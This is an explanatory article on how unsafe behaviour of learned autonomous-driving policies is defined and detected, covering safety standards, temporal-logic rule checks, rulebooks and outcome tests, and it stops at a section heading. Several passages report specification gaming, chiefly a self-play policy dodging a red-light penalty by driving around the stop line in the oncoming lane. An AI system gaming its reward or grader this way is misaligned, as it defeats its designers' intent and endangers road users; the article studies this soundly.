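# Adverse behaviour in autonomous vehicles: how deviation from safe driving is defined and detected

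## Learned driving systems and the words for their failures

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that uses sensors and software to drive itself for all or part of a trip. Engineers once wrote the rules for choosing the car's path by hand, but they increasingly train that part of the software on data. Nobody has settled when the resulting driving should count as a failure. Two cases involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show why unsafe driving is hard to define. One robotaxi passed a stopped school bus without touching anyone, and another struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported that US federal officials had inquiries open into both cases in January 2026.

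### What a driving policy does

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions. Its driving policy is the part that turns what the system perceives into a planned path or a control command. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes the traditional arrangement as five stages. Sensors record the surroundings, perception software picks out objects and lanes, a prediction stage estimates where other road users will go, a planner selects a path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

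Engineers call this a modular design. Each stage has its own task and tests, so a team investigating a crash can often find the stage that went wrong. The connections between stages are the weakness, because a perception stage that outputs only a box and a label for each object discards context the planner could have used, and if it misreads a traffic light, every later stage relies on the error.

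End-to-end design replaces the chain with a single trained system. An early example is ALVINN, a neural network from 1989. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a smaller grid from a laser range finder, passed both through 29 hidden units, and produced a curvature for the car to steer along. Current systems have far more internal structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as end-to-end when training couples its parts to the final driving plan, even if it contains recognisable maps, object lists or predictions. Most research systems now output a trajectory, which is a timed series of positions, because software can check it for collisions and road edges before the car follows it, which is much harder to do with a bare steering command.

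Waymo's vehicles fall between the two designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals run end to end through its model, but the model also produces explicit objects and road layouts, and a separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory. In August 2026 the company's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo also trains end to end, as Tesla does. The technical gap is therefore narrower than the warning suggests, and Waymo is defending the independent check on the output. That check needs a definition of a bad trajectory, which Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from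 Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) outlines as a path that breaks physical limits or traffic laws, or that risks a collision.

### Who is watching the road

The consequences of a bad trajectory depend on whether a human is there to correct it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the usual scale of driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while a human driver monitors the road and takes over when something goes wrong. At Level 4, the system also does the monitoring and handles its own failures, but only within limited conditions, such as a particular city or type of road, called the operational design domain. Level 3 still needs a person ready to take over, and Level 5 has no limits on where the system can drive. The term automated driving system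 (ADS) applies from Level 3 upwards.

ISO (2022), the international standards body, gives the example of a Level 2 highway assistant that steers along a wrong path. Harm follows only if the driver is inattentive and the camera that should detect inattention also fails. The safety record of a Level 2 car therefore depends partly on its drivers, and a poor policy with alert supervisors can look like a good one. This problem does not arise at Level 4, because nobody in the car is supposed to correct the policy. Waymo calls the gradual improvement of a Level 2 system into a driverless one a "false summit". The company has a commercial interest in that view, but regardless of that interest, supervised miles do not show what the policy would have done if the driver had not intervened.

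### How training produces a policy

In imitation learning, engineers record human drivers and adjust the model until its output is close to what the human did in the same situation. A common measure of closeness is squared distance. If p(t) is the position the model plans for time t and h(t) is the position the human reached at that time, training reduces the sum of ‖p(t) − h(t)‖² over the path.

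This measure treats the recorded path as the only correct one, though often several would be correct. Guan and colleagues describe a logged trajectory as "one human driver's realization under one interaction history". At a turn across oncoming traffic, a sensible driver may wait, creep forward or go. If the recorded driver waited, the measure penalises the other two choices. A model trained on a mixture of all three may also learn an average that no sensible driver would choose.

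Imitation has a further weakness that appears only when the policy is driving. Recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of a car halfway out of its lane. When a small error takes the car there, the policy has little relevant training, so its next output tends to be worse, and the errors can compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. ChauffeurNet, a planner from 2019, countered this by adding artificially disturbed paths to the training data, so that the model also had examples of recovery.

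Reinforcement learning needs no human recordings. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, such as points for progress along the route and a penalty for a collision. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Waymo uses this method in simulation, together with an automated "Critic" that flags poor driving. The method remains less common than imitation in published research, and Guan and colleagues judge it most useful as a supplement, for teaching a policy to interact with others and to recover from its own errors.

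Designers who train a driving policy with a reward have to decide in advance what is bad and how bad it is. Suppose they penalise collisions but not near misses. A policy that repeatedly passes within centimetres of cyclists would then score well on that reward. The training worked, so it would be wrong to call this behaviour a departure from training, and any fault lies in the reward.

The same uncertainty affects testing. Open-loop evaluation compares a planned path with a recording, and the policy never controls the car. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy drive, in simulation or on a road, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. If a policy always plans to be half a metre too far to the left, its error in an open-loop test stays at half a metre, because each new frame starts from where the human actually drove. In a closed-loop test the error accumulates, and the car may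 drift out of its lane. Open-loop scores can also penalise good driving, for example when a policy moves out around a parked van earlier than the recorded driver did. Guan and colleagues also cite evidence that some models do well in open-loop tests by relying heavily on the car's own motion and making little use of the camera images.

Waymo compares replayed recordings to stepping into a video, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. In closed-loop simulation the traffic does react, but this takes more computing, and the results depend on how realistic the simulated road users are. If they brake more readily than real drivers do, the policy will look safer than it is. The tester must also still decide which events to count as failures.

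### The missing specification

Deviation is easy to define for most engineered parts. A brake controller, for example, has a specification for how much pressure to apply for each movement of the pedal, and it deviates when it applies a different amount. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, relies on such specifications. Engineers following its V-shaped process refine requirements step by step down to individual components, then verify each step against its specification.

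A learned component does not fit this process. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) traced the problem to the training set, which replaces the specification and is necessarily incomplete. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a specification covers a potentially infinite range of cases, whereas a training set is a finite list of examples and gives no assurance about the cases in between. Both papers discuss what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. The 2017 analysis accepts that a high-level requirement is possible, namely that the component must identify pedestrians. The difficulty is in writing the more detailed requirements, which would have to define the patterns of pixels that make up a person in a wheelchair or a child half hidden by a bin.

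Planning errors are even harder to define than perception errors. If a detector misses a pedestrian, anyone can confirm from the recording that the pedestrian was there, but no comparable fact settles whether a car should pass a row of parked vehicles at 25 or 30 kilometres an hour.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that much of the difficulty attributed to machine learning comes from the open world, in which developers cannot foresee every situation however they build the software. In their hypothetical example, an automated vehicle approaches a row of parked cars as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The developers' specification did not mention hidden areas that might contain people, so the vehicle follows its lane too fast to stop. Hand-written software built to the same specification would have the same gap. Developers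 must therefore first revise the specification to include hidden areas and require the vehicle to respond to people who may emerge from them. They can then label those areas in the training data.

The argument is persuasive about where the gap comes from, but learned policies are still harder to judge than hand-written ones. An engineer can read hand-written rules and work out what the vehicle will do in a situation nobody planned for. Nolte and colleagues themselves describe large networks as black boxes in practice, and they adopt the ISO/PAS 8800 definition of an AI model as something that produces results "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

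The 2017 analysis proposed a partial solution: a "safety envelope" of behaviours that engineers know to be safe, from which the learned component must choose. Engineers would then have to describe only the limits of acceptable driving, which is less work than describing good driving in full, but they would still have to agree on those limits.

### Malfunction, insufficiency and hazard

Two ISO standards cover different ways a vehicle's own systems can make it dangerous. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed circuit or a programming error that corrupts a command. ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that the intended function is safe, so a malfunction is a departure from it. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without such a fault. It concerns the safety of the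 intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from "functional insufficiencies".

A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as an incomplete rule about following distance that leaves a cruise control too close to the car in front. It can also be a performance limit, such as a sensor range too short for the task. Most of the troubling behaviour of learned policies falls under SOTIF, because the software runs as its developers built it.

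In one of ISO's examples, a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes on a highway even though nothing has broken. The circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition, the inaccurate recognition is a performance insufficiency, and the needless braking is hazardous behaviour. The hazard is the potential source of harm that this behaviour creates, here a collision from behind. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) add in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that a hazard stays latent until the surroundings supply the other conditions needed for harm. The braking harms no one on an empty road, but with another car close behind it becomes a hazardous event, and harm follows if nobody manages to control it.

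In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts search for hazardous behaviour by applying guide words, such as "loss of function" or "more than intended", to each function of a system and imagining how it could deviate. Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, cites an analysis of a lane-centring system that applied seven guide words to 24 functions and found 113 hazardous malfunctions. Analysts must then work out which deviations are dangerous and in what situations. A car that brakes slightly too gently but still stops ten metres short of an obstacle has deviated without creating a hazard. The method requires a description of what the vehicle ought to do, which a learned policy lacks.

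ISO 21448's definition of a hazard depends on hazardous behaviour, but hazardous behaviour is not one of the standard's 34 defined terms. Acceptance criteria can set the threshold, for instance as physical limits beyond which a behaviour counts as hazardous, but someone has to choose those criteria. The standard defines intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". A vehicle can therefore behave as its developer intended and still pose a risk that society considers unacceptable. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, allowed for that possibility in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an inquiry into both the system's intended behaviour near schools and whether the car "exercised appropriate caution".

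### Four candidate tests

"Adverse behaviour" has no settled technical definition, and ISO 21448 does not list the term. As a working term, it means driving that should count against the policy as a deviation from safe driving. There are four competing tests for identifying such driving. A rule test counts every infraction, or breach of a traffic rule, even if it has no consequences. An outcome test counts only harm that actually occurs, such as a collision or an injury. A margin test counts unsafe states, in which the vehicle no longer has room to avoid a crash if others act in foreseeable ways, even when no crash happens. A reference-driver test counts situations that a chosen real or modelled driver would have handled better than the policy did.

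## Infractions of traffic rules, and when breaking a rule is justified

Traffic law already exists and every other road user has to obey it, so checking for broken rules looks like the simplest way to identify adverse behaviour. Lawmakers first have to define what it means for the vehicle itself to break a rule, though, because traffic law is written for drivers. The police can charge a person who drives through a red light, but they have no one to charge if nobody is at the wheel.

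### An infraction without a driver

Under section 44 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if, while its authorised self-driving feature is active, it does something that would be an offence if an individual were in control. Conduct that would make someone liable to a penalty charge under road traffic law also counts, so minor breaches such as driving in a bus lane are included.

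The section also assumes that nobody can prove anything about the imaginary driver's mental state. Common traffic offences such as speeding or passing a red light still apply because they need no such proof, but an offence that depends on what the driver knew or intended would not. This suits a learned policy, because an inspector can establish from recordings where the car went but cannot reliably infer intent from a neural network. The definition does not require harm either, so a robotaxi that crosses a red light on an empty road has committed an infraction.

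The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets separate requirements for safety and legality. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "safely" if it travels to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if it has an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Parliament therefore accepted that authorised vehicles will sometimes break rules. A vehicle that habitually stops a metre past the line at junctions where nobody is crossing could meet the safety requirement but fail the legal one.

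The consequences of an infraction fall mainly on a company, the "authorised self-driving entity". *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the government's explanatory notes, describes this company as legally responsible for how the vehicle drives. After an infraction, the Secretary of State may send it a compliance notice or a monetary penalty. If other road users suffered loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance, a redress notice can order the company to put it right. An infraction is also a ground for suspending or withdrawing the vehicle's authorisation. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but is still responsible for unpaid tolls and for where the car stands after they leave it. None of this was operating yet in July 2026, when the official text still listed section 44 as prospective (not in force).

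The definition covers all traffic law without restating the rules, so engineers still have to work out what each rule requires of the car at each moment.

### Turning a red light into a formula

Suppose an engineer wants software to check recordings for red-light violations. The software needs only two signals, the colour of the light and the position of the car's front bumper relative to the stop line. The engineer turns these signals into statements that are true or false at each moment t. Let red(t) mean that the light is red, and let cross(t) mean that the bumper is passing over the line. The rule is that if red(t) is true, cross(t) must be false.

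It remains to say when the connection has to hold, and temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about time, provides the notation. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark that tests driving software against ranked rules, use two of its operators. "Globally", written G, means that a statement is true at every moment in an interval. "Eventually", written F, means that it is true at one moment at least. With T as the length of the recording, the red-light rule becomes:

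G[0,T] ( red(t) → not cross(t) )

A program can now check the rule at each moment of the recording. If the light turns red at 4.0 seconds and the bumper crosses the line at 4.3 seconds, the statement in brackets is false at 4.3 seconds, and a single false moment breaks an "always" rule. If the bumper had crossed at 3.9 seconds, the car would have complied with the rule.

Small differences in how a rule is worded can change whether a driver is judged to have broken it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the example of a rule that a car facing a red light must eventually stop before the intersection. A literal check would fail a driver who slows down on the approach, sees the light turn green and legally drives through without stopping.

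In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy by having it drive among copies of itself in simulation, then tested it in CARLA, a simulator that defined red-light violations differently. Their training software penalised a car whose outline touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA penalised a car that had not fully entered the intersection when the light turned red, even if it had already crossed the line. They inspected 110 of the red-light violations that CARLA recorded and estimated that about 84% came from this difference.

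In the other 16%, the policy had learned to exploit a gap in the training rule. The simulated stop line covered only the lane leading into the intersection, so the car avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. The car still ran a red light, which the designers had meant the rule to prevent.

### How badly a car broke the rule

A true-or-false check gives the same verdict to a car that misses a required gap by a centimetre and to one that misses it by five metres. Signal temporal logic, a version that works with measured quantities, can also give a signed margin, which engineers call robustness. Take the rule "always keep at least 8 m from the vehicle ahead", and let d(t) be the gap in metres. The margin at each moment is d(t) − 8. If a recording contains gaps of 12, 9 and 7 m, the margins are +4, +1 and −1 m. An "always" rule has to hold at the worst moment, so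 its robustness is the smallest of the three:

robustness = min(12 − 8, 9 − 8, 7 − 8) = −1 m

The minus sign means the car broke the rule, and the number shows by how much. If the last gap had been 8.2 m, the result would have been +0.2 m, meaning the car had only just complied. An "eventually" rule is met if its condition holds at least once, so its robustness is the largest margin instead of the smallest. Some onboard guards use margins like these to correct a command before the car carries it out.

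A breach can be measured by its worst moment or by adding up the shortfalls at every time step. Suppose the required gap is 8 m, and one car drops to 7 m for a single time step while another follows at 7.6 m for five steps. The first car did worse at its worst moment, when it was 1 m short against 0.4 m for the second, but the second car has the larger total, 2 m against 1 m. Chang and colleagues use the worst moment by default for the gap between vehicles, and tried the sum as an alternative.

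Chang and colleagues tested how much the way traffic rules are formalised affects which driving path ranks higher under their rules. They used pairs of paths from 92 scenarios that earlier researchers had asked people to compare. Scoring violations by their sum instead of their worst moment reversed the choice in only 6 pairs. Requiring only the car's centre point, instead of the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road reversed it in 69, although both versions are plausible translations of the same law.

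Margins for different rules are in different units, so a car that must break one of two rules cannot choose between them by comparing the margins. For example, one cannot tell from the numbers alone whether following another car 1 m too closely is worse than exceeding the speed limit by 1 km/h.

### What resists translation

Rules about observable actions are the easiest to turn into automated checks. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) converts parts of the UK Highway Code into database queries that return a pass or a fail. One example tests whether a car's indicator was on for the five seconds before it crossed into a motorway exit lane. Another, for overtaking a parked vehicle, measures the distance to the nearest oncoming vehicle when the car starts to enter the next lane and compares it with a safe distance. The Highway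 Code does not give that safe distance as a number, so the researchers had to derive it from a physical model.

Harper and colleagues also found that many checks may require information about what the car intended. A car that indicates for an exit and then carries on may have given a false signal or changed its plan for a good reason, and its path would look the same in both cases. The British definition of an infraction leaves out mental state, but some of the rules it relies on are hard to check without considering it.

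*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) explains that a Highway Code rule with the word "MUST" restates a legal duty, and a driver who breaks it commits an offence. Rule 171, for example, requires drivers to stop behind the line at a junction with a stop sign. Most of the other rules describe how a good driver behaves, in phrases such as "take extra care". People understand these phrases from experience, but a program needs additional rules to supply the common sense that the text leaves out.

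Vague standards are also part of the law, so leaving out the vaguer rules would not solve the problem. Careless driving is an offence in Britain, defined as driving that falls below what a competent and careful driver would do. Sartor and colleagues quote the similar standard for negligence in civil law, which is based on what "a reasonable man" would have done. A car can therefore commit an infraction by driving without due care. The rule test then depends on a reference-driver test, because the only way to establish a lack of due care is to compare the car's driving with that of an imagined good driver.

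Researchers who need a number have to invent one. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, wanted to check Rule 126 of the Highway Code, which concerns leaving enough space to stop. They start with a basic stopping distance and multiply it by a factor for the conditions:

required distance = basic stopping distance × max(traffic, visibility, road, vehicle)

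The formula uses only the largest factor. If a wet road called for a factor of 2 and fog for a factor of 1.5, a car on a wet road in fog would need twice the basic distance, the same as on a wet road in clear weather. A careful driver would probably leave more distance in the fog. Dagda and colleagues describe the formula as their own numerical interpretation of the rule, and another team could reasonably multiply the factors instead.

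Many traffic rules apply only in certain places or scenes. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a left turn, whose legality may depend on the signal, the road markings and the right-of-way rules all at once. They tried to use a language model to match rules to scenes automatically. They extracted 310 provisions from four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard, and described traffic scenes with 227 tags for features such as junction type, weather and road markings. The model then had to decide which tags each provision covered.

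At first, the model identified 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it chose were correct. For example, if a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added tags for intersections and crosswalks that the text did not specify. Jian and colleagues then trained a short set of extra inputs for each tag, which raised the share of chosen tags that were correct to 76%. The model still identified about 96% of the correct tags.

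In a second task, the model had to state what a car must do and must not do in 896 combinations of scene features. Its answers scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, about twice the best results from conventional methods. These scores measure how many words an answer shares with one the researchers prepared. An answer can share most of those words and still omit an important exception, so a score of 0.77 does not mean 77% of the prohibitions were legally correct. The model was small, with 8 billion parameters, and the strongest current models might do better.

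Rules would still conflict even if they were translated perfectly. Chang and colleagues describe a scooter rider who fell out of the bicycle lane and onto the road in front of a Waymo car. The car swerved into the lane to its left and almost crossed into oncoming traffic. It could not both stay in its lane and avoid the rider, so a checker that treated every rule as absolute would have recorded a failure whatever the car did.

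### How often learned policies break rules

Jian and colleagues ran the largest recent field test, installing an automatic compliance monitor in 20 automated driving systems from research institutions during a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads and had to react to virtual traffic added by software. Across 15 scenarios, 85% of the systems illegally crossed lane markings, such as double solid yellow lines or a solid white line during a lane change. More than half failed to yield to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crosswalks. Experts reviewed and confirmed the monitor's findings.

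Jian and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke violations, modelling them on situations in which human drivers often break the rules too, so the percentages are not everyday rates. Each percentage is the share of systems that committed a given type of violation, not how often a system would do so per kilometre. The systems were research entries, so the results are limited evidence about commercial robotaxis, but the weakness was common among these 20 systems. Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems represent other road users simply as physical objects, with no information about who has priority, which could lead a system to avoid hitting an ambulance but not give way to it.

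A model that does not learn priority from its training data might learn it from explicit feedback about the rules. Dagda and colleagues tested this on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text and produces driving commands and a written explanation. They first trained it to imitate an automated expert in CARLA, then added reinforcement learning with a reward for complying with three rules from the Highway Code. For each rule, the model scored +1 when it complied and −1 when it did not, averaged over the moments when the rule applied.

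| Rule | After imitation | After rule feedback (best method) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Safe following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Priority for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users | −1.00 | 1.00 |

Before the rule feedback, the model had an overall pass rate of 92.9%, even though it failed the priority rule every time that rule applied. The overall rate was high because the other rules supplied most of the checks. The model also complied with the speed rule only 43.6% of the time on icy roads. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the expert it imitated, which did not always obey the rules itself.

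The perfect scores after training warrant some caution because the same software supplied the reward and graded the test, so the model was learning to satisfy that particular checker. For the priority rule, the software checked whether the car began to slow down as required, but not whether the pedestrian got across. The evaluation was also open-loop, using about 3,600 stored images.

Sisask and colleagues studied what a driving policy learns about traffic rules without being taught them directly. They trained the policy through self-play, with no human examples and no reward for how it treated pedestrians. In 64 simulated scenarios, a pedestrian walked over a crosswalk in front of the car. The car stopped before the crosswalk in 14% of cases, drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%, and drove across behind the pedestrian in 71%.

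Sisask and colleagues count the 71% as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85%. Under a rule that cars must stay off the crosswalk while anyone is on it, the same driving would comply in only 14% of cases. A third possible rule is that the car must not make the pedestrian slow down or change direction. The simulation cannot test this rule because its pedestrians followed a fixed path however close the car came. When the pedestrian was still waiting at the kerb, the policy stopped in 39% of cases.

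The junction results show that cars can avoid crashes while breaking traffic rules. In 63 scenarios, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on course to collide, one on the main road and the other behind a line where it should have given way. No collisions occurred, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of cases. Hiding the line from the policy changed its behaviour in only one scenario. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who had priority. That works among copies of the same policy, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

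A count of infractions can also make a policy look more dangerous than it was. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations from their CARLA tests. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In another 24%, the car did stop for other traffic, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. A test that only checks whether the rule was broken does not distinguish these dangerous violations from the others.

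### Exceptions and necessity

Traffic law already allows for some justified departures from its rules. One method is to write exceptions into the rule in layers. A rule might forbid crossing a solid line, then permit it when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, and then withdraw that permission when traffic is approaching. A checker can handle all three layers as a single condition:

G[0,T] ( crossing the line → lane blocked and oncoming lane clear )

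In Sartor and colleagues' simulation of a small road network, monitors record every potential violation, and a separate validator then classifies each one as punishable or covered by an exception. Because the system keeps the full record, a court or regulator that later disagrees about an exception can still review the original event.

Exceptions to traffic rules cover only the situations that rule-makers anticipated. For other situations, many legal systems recognise a defence of necessity. In broad terms, a court may excuse a person who broke the law to prevent a more serious and imminent harm, if the person had no reasonable lawful alternative and the response was proportionate. A driver who crosses a solid line to avoid hitting a child could plausibly use this defence.

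This defence is hard to apply to an automated vehicle. A court considers necessity after the event, with time to hear evidence. A human driver can decide on the spot to risk a fine, but as Sartor and colleagues point out, developers have to settle an automated vehicle's general rules of behaviour when they build it. The defence also raises a legal difficulty, because English courts look at what the defendant reasonably believed about the danger, while section 44 of the British Act assumes that nobody can prove anything about the imaginary driver's mental state. The section does not mention defences, and it is unclear whether the swerve to avoid the child would count as an infraction. This uncertainty may matter little in practice, because the Secretary of State can choose not to impose a penalty.

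### Ranking the rules

Developers still need a method for deciding what the car should do when rules conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed one that was in use at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule r gives every possible outcome x a score r(x), where zero means full compliance and a higher number means a worse violation. In an example from *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the score for a lane rule is the furthest distance in metres that the car reaches over the divider.

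One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a more important rule on which it does better. When the rules form a single list from most to least important, software can compare two plans by going down the list to the first rule on which their scores differ. The plan that does better on that rule is preferred. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a similar method, which compares the most important rule that each plan breaks. If those rules have equal priority, the plan with the smaller violation is preferred, so a score of 0.1 is better than a score of 0.4.

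A weighted sum, the common alternative to a strict ranking, multiplies each violation by a number for its importance and adds the results. With the wrong weights, a large enough saving in travel time could outweigh a collision. A strict ranking prevents this, but it can be too rigid, since a tiny improvement on an important rule outweighs any loss on less important ones. Censi and colleagues reduce this rigidity by allowing rules of equal rank to share a weighted sum.

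Suppose a delivery truck has double-parked beside a solid line and blocked the whole lane, and the car behind it has had time to stop. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, avoiding a blocked route second and not crossing the solid line third. The possible plans then score as follows, with illustrative numbers.

| Plan | Collision | Route blocked | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
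| Stay behind the truck | 0 | 1 | 0 m |
| Pull out now, with the oncoming lane clear | 0 | 0 | 1.5 m |
| Pull out now, with a car approaching | 1 | 0 | 1.5 m |
| Let the approaching car pass, then pull out | 0 | 0 | 1.5 m |

If the oncoming lane is clear, staying behind the truck and pulling out are equally good at avoiding collisions, which is the first rule. Pulling out better satisfies the second rule, against staying blocked, so the car crosses the solid line and breaks only the least important of the three rules. If another car is approaching, pulling out at once would risk a collision, so the car waits for it to pass. If the rule against crossing the solid line ranked above the rule against staying blocked, the car would stay behind the truck until the truck left, holding up the street. Both rankings are safe, and they differ only in how they value a traffic rule against the flow of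 traffic.

Censi and colleagues showed a similar effect with planning software for their test car, which had to pass a stationary vehicle. When the rulebook ranked clearance above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When the ranking was reversed, the car stayed in its lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

If a car cannot stop and can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double solid line into an empty lane, almost any ranking will favour crossing. The choice is harder when the other lane is occupied, as in an experiment by Censi and colleagues. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when its software registered two vehicles about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 9.5² ÷ (2 × 3.5), or about 12.9 m, to stop, which made a collision unavoidable.

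With one rule covering all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more distance to brake and lowered its speed at impact. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two and put avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault ahead of avoiding those caused by others. The planner now kept the car in its own lane, where it hit the vehicle that was travelling the wrong way. The impact was faster, but the car was not at fault. One reason to prefer the split rule is that a driver who keeps to the correct lane should not have to compensate for someone else's mistake, though a passenger might still prefer the slower crash.

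With a rulebook that ranks possible plans, a test can count an infraction against the driving policy only if the car had a higher-ranked plan available. The car would then be allowed to cross the line to pass a truck on a clear road, but not to gain two places in a queue. The tester has to work out which other plans were physically possible and what the car could have known at the time, and a simple record of infractions doesn't include this information. Some benchmarks use a simpler test and excuse an infraction if the recorded human driver committed it too.

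### Who chooses the ranking

Someone has to decide how the rules in a rulebook are ranked, as Censi and colleagues acknowledge. They put human safety firmly at the top and regard almost everything below it as open to debate. They argue that public regulation should set the priorities for safety and liability, because engineers should not make those choices alone. Their production software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all of traffic law in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups.

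A ranking of rules can be tested by checking whether people agree with it. Chang and colleagues ranked groups of rules in advance, with safety-critical rules first and compliance with road layout second, and compared the results with human judgements of pairs of driving paths. The higher-ranked path was the one annotators preferred in about 81% of pairs. This is close to the practical limit, because the typical annotator agreed with the group's overall preference only about 84% of the time. The result suggests that a written ranking can capture much of what people consider reasonable driving, although a path people prefer is not necessarily lawful.

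The same study gives some support to the objection. When Chang and colleagues adjusted the ranking separately for each scenario, agreement rose to about 86%. Some of that gain is expected because they fitted each ranking to the same judgements used to test it, but one of the changes also has an independent justification. In a scene where several pedestrians walked up close to the car, the default ranking favoured swerving away to restore the required gap. Most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. No fixed ranking of "keep your distance" and "be predictable" matches people's preferences in every scene.

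The best reply to the objection is that every driving policy makes these choices, whether or not anyone has written them down. A policy that learned by imitation will sometimes cross a solid line and sometimes wait, and its priorities are spread across millions of numerical weights that nobody can read. Regulators can read a rulebook, ask why staying behind a solid line ranks below getting past a blocked route, and require the developer to change the order. They would also have to examine the scoring formulas, because replacing "the whole car" with "the centre of the car" in a formula can alter the result without changing the order. A learned policy may not follow the ranking its developers intended, so regulators would also need to test the car's driving against the rulebook they approve.

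## Unsafe outcomes and how they differ from infractions

Even a carefully ranked rulebook counts breaches that hurt nobody and omits injuries that a car causes without breaking a rule. An alternative is an outcome test, which counts driving against the policy only if it contributed to an unsafe outcome, meaning a collision, injury or other harm that actually occurs.

### Harm with and without an infraction

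Anyone applying this test has to decide how small a harm to count, because counting every scrape gives a very different total from counting only injuries. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. According to Waymo's safety data page, the order covers any physical contact that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death. Most data on human crashes include only those with enough damage to lead to a police report. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

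The tester also has to decide whether the policy contributed to the harm. If someone drives into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the robotaxi was in a crash, but its policy did nothing to cause it. A policy can also contribute to a crash without its car touching anything, for example by braking for no reason so that the driver behind swerves into a cyclist. Waymo leaves these no-contact crashes out of its comparisons with human drivers because police records leave out human-driven cars that play the same role. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can exclude harm that the policy helped to cause.

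Infractions and harm can combine in four ways.

| | Someone is harmed | Nobody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **The car breaks a rule** | It runs a red light and hits a cyclist | It rolls past a stop sign on an empty street |
| **The car breaks no rule** | It is within the speed limit when a child runs out and it cannot stop in time | It stops at a red light, waits and drives on |

The policy fails both a rule test and an outcome test in the collision with the cyclist, and passes both in the ordinary stop at a red light. The two tests give different results for the stop sign and the child. Some events cannot be clearly placed in the table until investigators finish. In the case of the child struck near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, Education Week (2026) reported that NHTSA would check whether Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit near schools.

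An infraction and a harm can also coincide by chance. Suppose a car stops a metre past the line at a junction, and a driver looking at a phone hits it from behind. The extra metre made no difference, so grouping this crash with the one caused by running a red light would be misleading. The investigator must check whether the harm would still have happened if the car had obeyed the rule.

Driving can be poor without breaking a rule or harming anyone, and an outcome test would not detect such driving. The Autopian's *Waymo Report Suggests Automated Vehicles Are Better At Avoiding Crashes Than Humans* describes a Waymo car that sat at a green light because pedestrians kept crossing in front of it, holding up the human driver behind.

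### The case for judging by outcomes alone

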